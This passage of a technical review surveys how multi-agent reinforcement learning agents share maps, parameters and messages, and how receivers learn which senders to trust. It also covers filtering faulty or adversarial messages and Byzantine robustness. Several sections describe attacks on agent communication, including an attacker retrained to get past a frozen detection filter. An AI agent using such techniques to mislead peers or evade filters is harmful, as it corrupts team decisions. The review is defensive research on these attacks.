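| (2,3) | | Clear (2) | | Clear (2) |
| (3,1) | Clear (12) | Clear (30) | | Clear (12) |
| (3,2) | | Clear (3) | Clear (59) | Clear (3) |
| (3,3) | | | Clear (58) | Clear (58) |

C's path runs through the middle cell, which C remembers as clear. A has seen an obstacle there more recently, so B keeps A's record. B can still reach its goal in four moves through (2,1), (3,1) and (3,2). Passing a record on does not reset its age.

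A and B have five records each. They agree on (1,2) and (3,1), so their maps share two of eight different records, and J is 2/8, or 0.25. B takes a weighted average of its parameters and A's. A parameter that is 0.40 in B's network and 0.90 in A's becomes 0.45.

If A updates its map in the same way, the two maps will be nearly identical and J will be close to 1. The robots then stop averaging until they have seen different things again. This keeps two robots that travel together from averaging at every step, which is a useful effect that Du and colleagues don't mention.

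### How quickly a record loses its value

The freshness rule ignores how reliable each record was to begin with. Suppose a cell switches between clear and blocked with a probability of 1% at each step. A record that was right d steps ago is still right with probability ½ + ½ × 0.98^d. If B looked 20 steps ago with a perfect sensor, its record has an 83% chance of being right. If A looked 10 steps ago with a sensor that is right 80% of the time, its record has about a 75% chance. The rule would still replace B's record with A's because A's is newer.

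Du and colleagues also give each record a weight that should fall with age. Their formula is

weight = e^(d/2)

where d is the time since the last visit, counted as 0.01 per step. This weight rises with age. It is 1.65 after 100 steps and 4.48 after 300, the length of an episode. Counting d as negative would make it fall, to 0.61 and 0.22. However, the freshness rule compares the same d and keeps the record with the smaller value, so with negative ages it would keep the older record. The minus sign therefore has to go into the formula, as e^(−d/2), which halves a record's weight about every 139 steps. The mistake may be only a misprint, but it matters to anyone who builds the method from the paper. Time-aware agents receive the average weight of their records as a bonus for exploring, so with the formula as it stands they would earn more by letting their maps go out of date.

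Even the corrected formula reduces the weight of every record at the same rate. Records of a wall and of a cleaning cart both lose half their weight in 139 steps, even though the cart may move and the wall will not.

### What the overlap test selects

The test is meant to find peers with a lot of new knowledge, but it finds peers whose maps differ from the receiver's, and a map can differ because it is wrong or nearly empty. For example, if B knows 20 cells and has labelled them all correctly, its map can still differ from the receiver's because B hasn't labelled the other cells.

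| Peer's map | Overlap | Does B average with this peer? |
|---|---|---|
| The same 20 cells, all correct | 20/20 = 1 | No |
| The same 20 cells, 7 of them wrong | 13/27 = 0.48 | Yes |
| 5 of B's 20 cells, all correct | 5/20 = 0.25 | Yes |
| B's 20 cells and 20 more, all correct | 20/40 = 0.50 | Yes |

Only the peer in the last row knows anything about the map that B doesn't. A peer that confirms everything B knows fails the test, but the same peer passes once a third of its labels are wrong, and a beginner passes easily.

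Two separate numbers would work better. The first is how often the labels agree on cells that both robots have seen recently, and the second is how many cells the peer knows that B does not. The faulty peer would score 65% and 0, the beginner 100% and 0, and the well-travelled peer 100% and 20. Neither number measures how well the peer acts, which matters because B is about to copy part of the peer's policy as well as its map.

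The idea of favoring different experience is still reasonable, because a peer that has seen only what B has seen can add little.

Du and colleagues found that averaging parameters with poorly performing agents sometimes made other agents worse, and they recommend keeping the mixing weight as low as possible. A low weight limits the damage from one exchange, but a fixed weight doesn't adjust for how much the receiver has already learned. Plain averaging also doesn't protect against a sender that deliberately transmits extreme parameters.

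### What the results support

Du and colleagues tested five kinds of agent on a 10-by-10 and a 20-by-20 grid. The simplest learned alone without a map. The other four successively added the map, awareness of time, sharing without regard to goals, and finally the full method. Agents that shared without regard to goals treated everyone as an advisor, so they never exchanged parameters. The scores are average rewards per step.

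| Goals and grid | Alone | Alone, with map | Alone, with map and time | Sharing without goals | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, small, fixed | 0.118 | 0.135 | 0.132 | 0.106 | 0.139 |
| One goal, small, changing | 0.176 | 0.207 | 0.198 | 0.168 | 0.191 |
| One goal, large, fixed | 0.233 | 0.232 | 0.239 | 0.216 | 0.229 |
| One goal, large, changing | 0.243 | 0.225 | 0.236 | 0.237 | 0.235 |
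| Two goals, small, fixed | 0.134 | 0.144 | 0.112 | 0.163 | 0.144 |
| Two goals, small, changing | 0.203 | 0.220 | 0.223 | 0.208 | 0.225 |
| Two goals, large, fixed | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.224 | 0.232 |
| Two goals, large, changing | 0.251 | 0.243 | 0.247 | 0.246 | 0.233 |

The reported scores don't support Du and colleagues' conclusion that goal-aware and time-aware sharing significantly improves performance. Agents that communicate score highest in three of the eight rows, all on the small grid. The simplest agents score highest in three others, all on the large grid. The reported spread is between 0.03 and 0.07, and the gap between the best and worst agents is as large as the spread in only one row.

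The scoring also favors time-aware agents because it includes an exploration bonus, which Du and colleagues set to zero for the other agents. With the corrected formula, the bonus can add as much as 0.1 per move, about twice the largest gap in the table. The fairest comparison is between agents that all receive it. Averaged over the eight rows, the full method scores 0.204, as do time-aware agents that have a map but never communicate. Agents that share without regard to goals score 0.196.

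Some results weakly favor the full method. When all agents had the same goal, it beat sharing without regard to goals in three of four rows. Matching agents by goal excluded nobody there, so the fuller exchange between peers may have helped. On the large, fixed grid with two goals, its agents tended to need fewer steps and reach their goals more often than the others, although their average reward was lower. But on the large grid, agents of every kind reached their goals in only a few episodes.

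Having any map raised the score in every small grid and lowered it in every large one, possibly because the network receives an average over all the cells in the map. A newly discovered obstacle makes up a hundredth of that average on the small grid but only a four-hundredth on the large one.

### Does it help to match goals?

Later in 2025, Du, Nguyen and colleagues tested goal matching more directly in *Goal-Oriented Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Agent Teams*. Their agents kept no maps and exchanged only network parameters. Three agents learned on a 10-by-10 grid of connected rooms. Agents 1 and 2 had the same goal, and agent 3 had a different one. The table gives the average number of steps in successful episodes.

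| Who averages parameters | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 243 | 178 | 166 |
| Everyone, at any distance | 214 | 223 | 179 |
| Everyone within sight | 219 | 174 | 171 |
| Agents with the same goal, at any distance | 126 | 101 | 166 |
| Agents with the same goal, within sight | 171 | 136 | 166 |

The spread is large, at around 80 to 110 steps, but the pattern is clearer than in the earlier tables. Averaging with everyone at any distance gave a lower overall reward than not sharing. Averaging with the same-goal partner at any distance nearly halved the steps for agents 1 and 2, and these agents learned fastest, but their performance then declined. Agents that averaged only within sight of their partner were behind for the first 1,300 episodes but kept improving.

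Du and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, but loss of diversity could also explain it. This method has no overlap test, so partners average their networks at every step they are in range. If the weight were 0.1, each step would close about a fifth of the gap between two networks. After ten steps, only about a tenth of the gap would remain, apart from what each agent had learned in the meantime. Two agents that start in different rooms would soon have almost the same policy.

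A fourth agent showed that having the same goal isn't enough for averaging to help. Agent 4 shared agent 3's goal and started closer to it. Alone, agent 4 needed 87 steps and agent 3 needed 166. When they averaged within sight of each other, they needed 101 and 176. Du and colleagues suggest that the weaker agent made the better one worse. But the weaker agent did not improve either, so their policies may have suited different starting points. The differences are small compared with the spread, and either explanation could be wrong. In a test with ten agents, however, averaging within sight among agents with the same goal raised the success rate by 20% over learning alone.

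*Causal Knowledge Transfer for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2025) separates starting points from goals. Its agents first learn to cross a grid, and then the researchers add barriers. When an agent hits a barrier, it explores and records the moves that get it past. A statistical model estimates which detour leaves the shortest remaining path, and the agent stores the best one for each place and direction of collision. Another agent can then look up these detours without further training.

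When the two agents had the same start and destination, the teacher's detours were no better than the learner's own. When both differed, the teacher's detours made the learner's route less efficient. They helped when only the start or only the destination differed, though less as the barriers became more complex. This makes sense, since an agent with an identical task has little new to offer, while a detour that suits a very different task may lead away from the learner's destination. Goal matching alone would have accepted the useless detours and only some of the useful ones.

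Agents can also compare their current situations. Zu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *CCKS*, use a network that turns each agent's observation into a summary of the overall state of the game. A student then scores each teacher by

score = −(distance between the summaries) × (teacher's uncertainty)

and gives teachers with higher scores more weight. The aim is to favor teachers that are both certain and in a similar situation, but multiplying the two does not achieve this. A fully certain teacher gets the top score of 0 however different its situation is. The training also pushes all the agents' summaries to be as alike as possible, so the better it works, the less the distance reveals.

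In tests on StarCraft battles and simulated football, with five runs each, agents using CCKS learned faster and did better than agents using AdHocTD or CONS. When Zu and colleagues removed the summaries in one StarCraft task, performance was only slightly lower and less consistent. Much of the benefit may therefore come from other parts of the method, such as having a student choose again when it picks an action its teachers rate poorly.

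### Knowledge the receiver cannot use

Two agents with the same goal may need different routes because their abilities differ. *Collaborative Training of Heterogeneous Reinforcement Learning Agents in Environments with Sparse Rewards* (Andres, Villar-Rodriguez and Del Ser, 2022) trained two agents in separate copies of a 3D maze, with a reward only for reaching the goal. Only one agent could open a door to a corridor that made the route 20% shorter.

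The agents shared a critic that estimated a value for every action either of them could take. Each agent valued a place by averaging these estimates, weighted by its own action probabilities, so both could learn from the same estimates and still value the place differently. Suppose that opening the door is worth 9 and every other action there is worth 5. The place is then worth 8.2 to an agent that opens the door 80% of the time, and 5 to the agent that cannot open it.

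They also shared a curiosity bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times either agent had visited a place or, in another version, taken a particular action there. This discourages an agent from searching a room that its partner has already searched. But if the skilled agent often walks to the door and through it, the bonus along the way drops for the other agent too, even though the other agent could never take that route.

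Tree filtering corrects this. If the skilled agent opens the door at step 48, the method leaves that step and all earlier ones out of the less skilled agent's count. It still counts the later steps, because if the less skilled agent reaches those places by another route, an agent with at least its abilities has already explored from there. Suppose the less skilled agent has taken an action in some room 4 times and its partner has taken it 12 times, 8 of them on the way to opening the door. The less skilled agent's bonus is 0.50 by its own count, 0.25 by the shared count and 0.35 with filtering. Andres and colleagues tested a simpler version that discarded whole episodes in which the skilled agent had opened the door.

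| What the agents share | Skilled agent: episodes until 90% success | Other agent: episodes until 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not within 6,000 | Not within 6,000 |
| Critic | 1,522 | 1,110 |
| Critic and curiosity about places | 1,309 | 1,026 |
| Critic and curiosity about actions in places | 1,412 | 1,007 |
| The same, with tree filtering | 1,208 | 858 |

Andres and colleagues report that, in only three runs, filtering was 7.7% faster than the next best method for the skilled agent and 15% faster for the other. Adding filtering improved the skilled agent's result by 14%, nearly as much as its partner's, although filtering did not change the skilled agent's own count. The skilled agent may have benefited indirectly through the shared critic, but the gain could also be chance. The shared critic clearly made the largest difference.

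The program also had an oracle that identified which actions the less skilled agent could reproduce. Such an oracle is easy to supply when there is one door and one special action, but two robots with different motors may not know in advance which of each other's movements they can copy. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (2021) describes a way to estimate this by scoring how feasible each demonstrated path is for the learner's body. The learner then gives more weight to the more feasible paths.

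Different sensors cause another kind of mismatch, because one agent's network may not accept another's observations. *ASALT* leaves the source agents' networks unchanged and puts adapters in front of them to convert the new agents' observations into a form those networks can use. The new agents learn the adapters together with their own policies. In StarCraft battles, this sped up learning for both shrinking and growing teams, but the benefit depended on how much the old and new tasks differed.

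### When to borrow a policy and when to stop

A receiver may be able to use another agent's policy in some states but not others. *Context-Aware Policy Reuse* (2018) has the agent learn which of several old policies to use in each state, and proves that the agent eventually learns both the right choices and the best policy for its task. In *LISPR* (2020), the agent learns where a borrowed policy succeeds in the new task and starts it only there. If A's route to the ward works nine times out of ten from the lift but only twice out of ten from the kitchen, B would use it from the lift. B can learn these success rates partly from trips it made using its own policy, and doesn't need to know how A's policy works internally.

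In *An Efficient Transfer Learning Framework for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to agents that are all still learning. A central module picks one of the team's current policies for each agent to imitate. The agent still acts by its own policy, but its training also rewards it for becoming more like the chosen one. The module also learns when to end the imitation, and becomes more likely to do so when the chosen policy is worth clearly less than the best alternative.

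The module judges policies for agents with different rewards by predicting where a policy leads separately from how much reward each place gives. Suppose A's policy leads to the kitchen three times and to radiology once, after discounting. The policy is worth 15 to an agent that gets a reward of 5 per visit only in the kitchen, and 5 to an agent that gets the same reward only in radiology. The prediction of where the policy leads is the same for both agents, so experience from one agent can help judge the policy for another.

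On the simplest map of a Pac-Man game, learners playing the ghosts earned about 3 points with this method, compared with about 2.5 both when they learned alone and when they regularly merged everyone's policies into one. The advantage was larger on harder maps and, in a separate chasing game, with more agents. Replacing the module's separate predictions with ordinary value estimates reduced the benefit but did not remove it. These results are averages over ten runs, so they are steadier than most in this field.

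Korte and colleagues object that the framework offers all agents the same set of policies, and so assumes that the policies are equally reusable for everyone. This is a fair description of the version Yang and colleagues tested, though Yang and colleagues say each agent could have its own set. Korte and colleagues based their objection on the framework's design and did not run it.

Yang and colleagues themselves point to the weight that imitation gets in training:

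f(t) = 0.5 + tanh(3 − μt) / 2

The weight starts near 1, falls to 0.5 when μt reaches 3, and is about 0.002 when μt reaches 6. The researchers set μ by hand for each task, and warn that a bad value can cause negative transfer. The schedule depends only on how long training has lasted, so if the building changes late in training, an agent will learn almost nothing from a partner that has found the new route. *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy Transfer* (2020) describes a single-agent version in which the weight also depends on how likely the agent is to stop using the borrowed policy, so the weight can respond to how useful that policy currently seems.

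## How can an agent learn which senders and messages to trust?

In Good's theorem, an ideal agent is safe from bad messages because it knows how reliable each sender is. A real receiver has to estimate that reliability from data. Robot B could get such data by checking A's reports about the east corridor, but if it could always look down the corridor itself, it would have little need for the reports.

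### What B can compare a message with

B can check a message in five ways, and each leaves a gap.

| B compares the message with | What this can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Its own observations | A report that contradicts something B has seen | False reports about places B hasn't seen |
| Other senders' messages | One sender that disagrees with the rest | Errors that most senders share or have copied |
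| The same sender's recent messages | Sudden jumps, frozen values, impossible speeds | A steady error, or a lie that looks normal |
| The sender's record of being right | A sender that is often wrong | New senders, and senders that change |
| The reward B earns after using it | Harm from any cause | Which message caused the harm |

*Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the first check. An agent searching for a target receives a message that the target is at coordinates (1,1). The agent has already searched there and found nothing, so it can tell that the message is false. If it had only searched elsewhere, it would have no evidence against the message.

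Comparing messages works only if their errors are independent. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an attacker alters messages on some of the links between agents. A receiver can't tell from its neighbors' messages alone which ones the attacker has altered. Each agent therefore relays what it has received, and the others compare the copies that reach them by different paths. This can expose changes made in transit, but not an error by the original sender, because all the copies will contain the same error.

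Reward is the most general check and also the slowest. Suppose A's reports save B half a minute per trip on average, and trip times have a standard deviation of two minutes. To measure that saving with a standard error of a quarter of a minute, B needs 128 trips with the reports and 128 without. If B can instead look at the corridor after hearing a report, it can find out in one trip whether that report was right.

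### Learning which neighbors to ignore

In Reinforcement Learning-based Trusted Consensus (RLTC), agents use Q-learning to learn which neighbors to listen to. The tests use a deliberately simple task in which 9 or 16 agents on a square grid try to agree on a single bit, whose correct value is 1. Reliable agents start with 1, though in some tests each has up to a 30% chance of starting with 0 by mistake. Unreliable agents send 0 at every step.

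At the start of an episode, every agent trusts all its neighbors. An episode has 30 steps, and each step has three parts:

1. Each reliable agent collects the bits of the neighbors it trusts.
2. It replaces its own bit with a random pick from these and its own.
3. It may switch its trust in one neighbor on or off.

Without the third part, errors spread quickly. If one of an agent's four neighbors is unreliable and holds a 0 while everyone else holds a 1, the agent has a one in five chance of picking up the 0. It then passes the 0 on. Because only reliable agents change their bits, even one unreliable agent would turn the whole grid to 0 if the episode went on long enough.

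The developers tested teams in which 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the agents were unreliable. A larger share of reliable agents reached the right answer when they learned whom to trust than when all agents trusted each other, and the improvement was statistically significant. Learned trust also helped when unreliable agents sent random bits instead of constant zeros. With a quarter of the agents unreliable, performance stayed about the same on larger grids of up to 100 agents.

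However, the agents did not learn to judge their neighbors well. They often ignored reliable neighbors and kept their own bit, and two reliable agents often failed to trust each other. Errors in the starting bits barely affected their success, which is odd if they learned only whom to trust. For comparison, the developers ran agents that knew from the start who was reliable. Such an agent's bit always comes from some reliable agent's starting bit, so if 30% of those are wrong, the agent is right only 70% of the time on average. The right answer was 1 in every episode, so the RLTC agents may have learned partly to favor ones, which would not help them in a task where the answer varies.

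The agents also kept the same neighbors throughout 20,000 training episodes. A hospital robot that meets a new agent would need to decide much sooner whether to trust it.

*In Trust We Survive* (2026) describes a method that also learns trust from an agent's own reward, but doesn't need messages or fixed identities. The agent keeps a compact summary of how far it trusts others and uses it when choosing actions. This suits large groups of agents that don't know each other. However, B can't use a general level of trust to tell that A is reliable and C is not.

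### Turning down one message

RLTC switches a whole sender on or off. Yu and colleagues' method, Active Defense Multi-Agent Communication (ADMAC), gives each message its own weight. Most communicating agents feed all their messages into one neural network, which mixes them in such a complicated way that nobody can isolate the effect of one. ADMAC keeps the messages apart until the last step:

total preference = own preference + Σ weight × preference suggested by the message

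Each preference is a list with one number per action. An agent calculates its own preference from what it observes and remembers, and a separate part of the network turns each message into a suggested preference. Softmax then converts the summed preferences into action probabilities.

Suppose B's own preferences are 1.0 for the corridor, 0.5 for the detour and 0 for the lift. A's message gives −1.0, 1.5 and 0 for the same options. The weight on the message determines how much it changes B's choice.

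| Weight of A's message | Corridor | Detour | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 57% | 16% |
| 1 | 11% | 79% | 11% |

Yu and colleagues prove that giving a message more weight always makes the agent more likely to choose the action rated highest in the message and less likely to choose the one rated lowest. Lowering the weight of a suspicious message therefore reduces its influence on those two actions.

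The weight comes from a reliability estimator, a second network that takes the message and the receiver's observation and memory as input and outputs a number from 0 to 1. To train it, Yu and colleagues first let the agents learn the task without attacks, then replaced a third of the messages with random ones and another third with messages designed to make the best action less likely. They labelled a message reliable if it favoured the action the agent would most likely have taken if no messages had been tampered with, meaning that the message gave that action more than its average preference.

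The estimator therefore learns whether a message is useful rather than whether it is true. It counts a false message as reliable if the message happens to favor the right action, and an honest message as unreliable if it favors another action. These labels suit choosing the next action, but B could not use them to decide whether A is honest. Producing them also requires knowing what the agent would have done without the attack, which is easy to determine in a simulator but hard in a real setting such as a hospital.

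Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC with teams of five on three tasks:

- In Food Collector, agents search for food that belongs to them and tell others when they find theirs.
- In Predator Prey, agents that can see only the cells next to them must all reach a prey that stays in one place.
- In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but can't collect it, so it must guide the others there.

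The four attacks were random noise, the most harmful of ten random messages, and two methods that use the agents' own networks to calculate a harmful change, one in a single step and the other in five. Yu and colleagues trained the estimator without using any of these attacks.

ADMAC did best overall. Agents trained under attack were fairly robust, but did slightly worse than undefended agents when nobody attacked. A method that follows the consensus of several random subsets of messages did badly even without attacks, because it suppresses information that only one agent has.

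The estimator found 79% to 90% of the messages it was meant to find, depending on the task, and 76% to 86% of its selections were correct. Yu and colleagues also tested a hypothetical estimator that never makes a mistake. It did even better, and by a larger margin where the real estimator was less accurate. They acknowledge that ADMAC becomes less robust when messages are likely to contain information that nobody else has. Treasure Hunt is a clear example, since a receiver has no independent knowledge of where another agent's treasure is.

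### Learning which observations to share

When receivers can't judge messages themselves, a team can learn whose observations are worth sharing. *Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Extremely Noisy Observations* (Kilinc and Montana, 2018) is an early example. Three agents must reach three landmarks, but only one agent sees the landmarks' true positions. The other two see false positions, and in most versions no agent is told whether the positions it sees are true.

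In the MADDPG-M method, each agent calculates a number between 0 and 1 from its own observation. The agent with the highest number broadcasts its observation to the others, and all the agents use it for several steps before the next broadcast.

The agents have to learn both how to reach a landmark and whose observation to broadcast. If they fail to earn a reward, they may have followed a false observation or followed a true one badly. Kilinc and Montana separate these causes by rewarding the two policies differently. The policy for moving earns more the closer the agents get to the landmark positions in the broadcast, even if those positions are false. The policy for broadcasting earns more the closer they get to the real positions. Once the agents can follow any broadcast, a low reward for the broadcasting policy mostly means that the observation was wrong.

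The experiments covered six versions of the task. In three, one agent has the true map. That agent stays the same in one version, changes each episode in another, and is whichever agent is currently closest to the center in the third. In the other three versions, each agent sees one landmark correctly, but that landmark may be another agent's target, so the agents must also learn whom to tell.

MADDPG-M performed nearly as well as agents with perfect, preprogrammed communication in all six tests. Agents that received everyone's observations did reasonably well when the same agent always had the true map, but failed completely when the agent with the true map changed within an episode. So receiving the true map didn't help agents that couldn't tell which map was true.

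In the hardest broadcasting version, MADDPG-M chose the right agent 88.82% of the time. In the hardest version with individual recipients, each agent received the right observation 64.23% of the time, and all three did at once 28.98% of the time. Choosing at random would give about 33% and 4%, respectively. The agents still completed the task, perhaps because they got several chances per episode.

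The method relies on a trustworthy reward during training and on honest agents. A dishonest agent could take over the broadcast by always outputting the number 1. The method also passes only one observation at a time to each receiver, so it would not suit a task where B needs to combine reports from A and C.

### Checking messages against normal behavior

*Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies* (Rudzītis and Chiumento, 2025) presents a filter that learns what normal messages look like and sits in front of an existing policy without changing it. The method doesn't need examples of bad messages, as ADMAC does, or training from the start, as MADDPG-M does.

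They tested it on three simulated drones that had learned to fly in a V with perfect communication. They recorded 100 normal flights, which gave about 60,000 examples. For each example, they calculated features such as how much a drone's data had changed since the last step, whether its movement matched its reported speed, and how far it was from the center of the formation.

The filter then checks new messages with a standard method called the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the examples are around the new message with how crowded they are around its 20 nearest neighbors. If the examples are much sparser around the message, the filter rejects it and substitutes an average of that drone's recent data. Rudzītis and Chiumento set the threshold to flag the most unusual 5% of the normal examples.

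Detection with the best set of features reached an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Features that tracked changes over time scored 0.997 alone, while those that compared drones scored only 0.623. Adding a fifth group of features to the best four lowered the score to 0.699. The high scores are somewhat surprising, because a threshold that flags 5% of normal examples should also flag roughly 5% of new normal messages.

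The drones' flying improved much less. On average, the filter reduced the error in the formation by 6.8%.

| Condition | Reduction in formation error |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 9.5% |
| Constant offset | 6.8% |
| Frozen messages | 3.8% |
| 10% of messages corrupted | 8.3% |
| 20% corrupted | 6.1% |
| 30% corrupted | 6.0% |

One reason may be that each drone got the way to its own place in the formation from a source that never failed. It needed the other drones' messages mainly to avoid collisions and stay together, which limited how much correcting those messages could help. The replacement data are also imperfect. If a drone moves one meter per step, the average of its last five positions is three meters behind it. The researchers also tried extending the line through the last two trusted positions, which would remove this lag in steady flight, but averaging worked 13% better, possibly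 because extending a line magnifies small errors in the two positions.

The filter's main advantage is that it can protect a policy without retraining. But it assumes normal behavior stays the same, and Rudzītis and Chiumento did not test it against an attacker that imitates normal messages. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) instead prepares the policy during training. Its method models each link as reliable or unreliable, exposes the agents to many patterns of failure, and estimates how each message affects their behavior.

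### An attacker that learns the filter

Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, tested a filter against an attacker that could adapt to it. They trained a team to communicate, then turned one agent into an attacker. It kept acting normally but learned to alter its messages to reduce the team's reward. Its training also penalized messages that differed greatly from the originals, which made the attack harder to notice.

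In a hunting game with three predators, the attack lowered the team's score by 40%, or by 33% in a version that punished failed catches. Xue and colleagues then trained a filter in which a detector estimates which messages are malicious and a reconstructor tries to restore their original content. While the attacker stayed the same, the filter brought the score back close to its original level. In an easy traffic game, the attack had cut the success rate from 99.9% to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. Both stages were necessary, because the team performed poorly when either was replaced with random choices.

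Then the researchers froze the filter, which had nearly solved the problem, and let the attacker train again to get past it. The hunters' scores fell by about 30% in the version without punishment and 20% in the version with it.

Their answer treats attack and defense as a game in which one side gains what the other loses. Suppose there are two filters and two attacks, and the team earns these rewards:

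| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Filter 2 | 6 | 8 |

If the team always uses filter 1, the attacker picks attack 2 and the team gets 5. If it always uses filter 2, it gets 6. But if the team chooses at random, using filter 1 a third of the time and filter 2 the rest, it averages 7 against either attack. Even an attacker who knows these odds can't push the team's average below 7.

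There are more than two possible filters and attacks, so Xue and colleagues build the table up in rounds. In each round, they find the best mixture for each side, train a new attack against the current mixture of filters and a new filter against the current mixture of attacks, and add both to the table. They stop when training produces no better filter or attack, or after a set number of rounds.

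| Task | Reward with a single filter | Reward with a mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 40.74 | 41.75 |
| Hunting, failed catches punished | 31.91 | 35.38 |
| Traffic, easy | −4.24 | −4.08 |
| Traffic, hard | −9.80 | −9.33 |
| First StarCraft battle | 11.32 | 12.36 |
| Second StarCraft battle | 16.33 | 17.70 |

The mixture did better in every task, by between 2% and 11%. This gain is useful but modest, and it applies only to attacks similar to those found during training. The filter also needs labelled examples of malicious messages, and it works inside the communication system, where it checks messages before they are delivered.

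Yu and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical, since a useful message contains something the receiver doesn't know and an attacker may have replaced the entire message. This is a good objection to relying on reconstruction in general, but it may apply less to Xue and colleagues' experiments, where the penalty encouraged the attacker to leave some of the original message intact.

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026) raises another objection, that such defenses typically add communication stages and so require more resources to train and deploy. It proposes changing the format of the messages instead, from ordinary network outputs to symbolic codes that survive transmission errors better. That should help when the channel garbles a message, but not when the sender's report is false to begin with.

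### New senders

A receiver must choose how much to trust a sender it has never met. RLTC starts with full trust, which lets a bad sender do damage until the receiver notices, and again if it returns under a new name. Starting with no trust also has a drawback. In teams of language models with a limited budget for checking each other, *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found that the agent that never formed trust lost in every adverse scenario.

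B can't reliably judge a sender's accuracy from a few checks. Suppose a new sender is right either 90% or 60% of the time, and B considers both equally likely. If 8 of the first 10 reports B checks are right, the odds favor the 90% rate by only 1.6 to 1. If 80 of the first 100 are right, the odds favor it by about 111 to 1. A trust score that stores only the percentage would be 80% in both cases.

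In *The Role of Confidence for Trust-Based Resilient Consensus*, Ballotta and Yemini have agents weight evidence about a sender by how confident they are in it. This evidence comes from the physical channel, such as the radio link, so it does not depend on whether the message looks plausible.

B can also ask other agents about a new sender. *Dynamically Learning Sources of Trust Information* (2007) describes an agent that uses Q-learning to find out whether its own experience or other agents' opinions are the better guide. Reputation is most useful when B has no experience of its own yet, but B must then decide whose opinions to trust.

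### Senders that earn trust and then mislead

A sender with a long record of correct reports can remain trusted after it starts sending false ones. Suppose agent A has sent 100 correct reports and then starts to send only false ones. If agent B sets its trust in A to the fraction of A's reports that were correct, that trust falls to 50% only after 100 false reports.

B can react faster by giving recent reports more weight. If each new report makes up 10% of the score, trust falls below 50% after 7 false reports. If each makes up half, trust falls to 50% after one false report and 25% after two. But with that much weight on new reports, an honest sender that is right 90% of the time will also lose B's trust repeatedly, because two errors in a row are not rare. How fast B should forget old reports depends on how often senders change, which B also has to learn.

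*Multi-Agent Trustworthy Consensus under Random Dynamic Attacks* studies senders whose rate of malicious messages varies over time. Under its assumptions, reliable agents eventually classify their neighbors correctly with probability 1, and the chance of a mistake shrinks as evidence accumulates. Like Ballotta and Yemini's method, this one uses evidence of trustworthiness other than the messages themselves. The correct classification may also come too late for a robot that needs to reach the ward today.

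An attacker can also choose when to lie. Suppose A sends B nine true reports that each save one minute, then a false one that wastes 20. A's reports are 90% accurate, but B has lost a net 11 minutes. Scoring A by minutes saved and lost would show this, but only after B had lost the time. B can limit the loss by requiring more evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm, even from a sender it trusts.

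Trust can also make a team depend on a few well-connected agents, so losing one of them does a lot of harm. To spread communication more widely, *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training* (2025) uses an adversary to train the policy that decides who communicates with whom.

### Honest senders with unusual news

Any filter that flags unusual messages will also flag some true ones. Suppose 1% of messages are false, and a filter catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 messages, it flags about 10 false ones and 50 true ones, so more than four fifths of the flagged messages are true.

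B often most needs the messages that disagree with the majority. If nine robots remember the corridor as clear and one has just seen a barrier there, that one is right. Filters that use medians or trimmed averages protect against liars by discarding outlying reports, so they can discard this robot's report too. *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus* (2026) includes agreement with the majority in the trust scores it gives language models, which could penalize a dissenter even when it is right.

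A filter that rejects surprising records would also conflict with SUPER, in which agents share the transitions that surprised them most, because receivers would be likely to discard the records that senders chose to share. B can avoid this by treating an unusual report as a reason to check. If looking down the corridor takes ten seconds and an unnecessary detour adds a minute, B should look before believing or ignoring the report.

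Some trust scores reflect proximity rather than honesty. In *Predictive & Trust-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), agents score each neighbor from 0 to 1, and a neighbor earns full trust only if its predicted path stays close by. This can help agents that need to move together. But in a hospital, a robot working in another wing would score low even if all its reports were accurate.

A sender can also be reliable about one thing and not another. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* argues for scoring each skill separately, because one overall score hides where an agent is good. If A is right about corridors 95% of the time and about lifts 45% of the time, an average of 70% understates its reliability on corridors and overstates it on lifts. But separate scores need more data, because B has to check A's reports on each subject.

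Wrongful distrust is also harder to correct than wrongful trust. If B trusts A too much, it acts on A's reports and finds out when they are wrong, but if it stops listening, it never finds out when they are right. Similarly, a learner that underrates an action stops trying it. B can avoid this problem if it keeps recording A's reports and compares them with what it later sees, without acting on them. This takes some bandwidth and memory, but it lets A regain B's trust without sending B on any detours.

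## What can be guaranteed when some senders are faulty or malicious?

A filter that has learned from past attacks can fail against a new one, as happened when Xue and colleagues retrained their attacker. Other researchers therefore assume nothing about how bad senders behave, only that their number is limited. In the Byzantine model, some agents may send anything. They may also know the method, see the honest agents' data and work together. The model also covers broken sensors and crashed programs, because a method that withstands the worst possible messages also withstands accidental ones.

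### Averages, medians and trimmed means

Suppose five robots report how many minutes it takes to cross a corridor: 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 50. The mean is 10.8, although four of the five reports are close to 1. The median, which is the middle value in order of size, is 1.0. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, which gives about 1.03.

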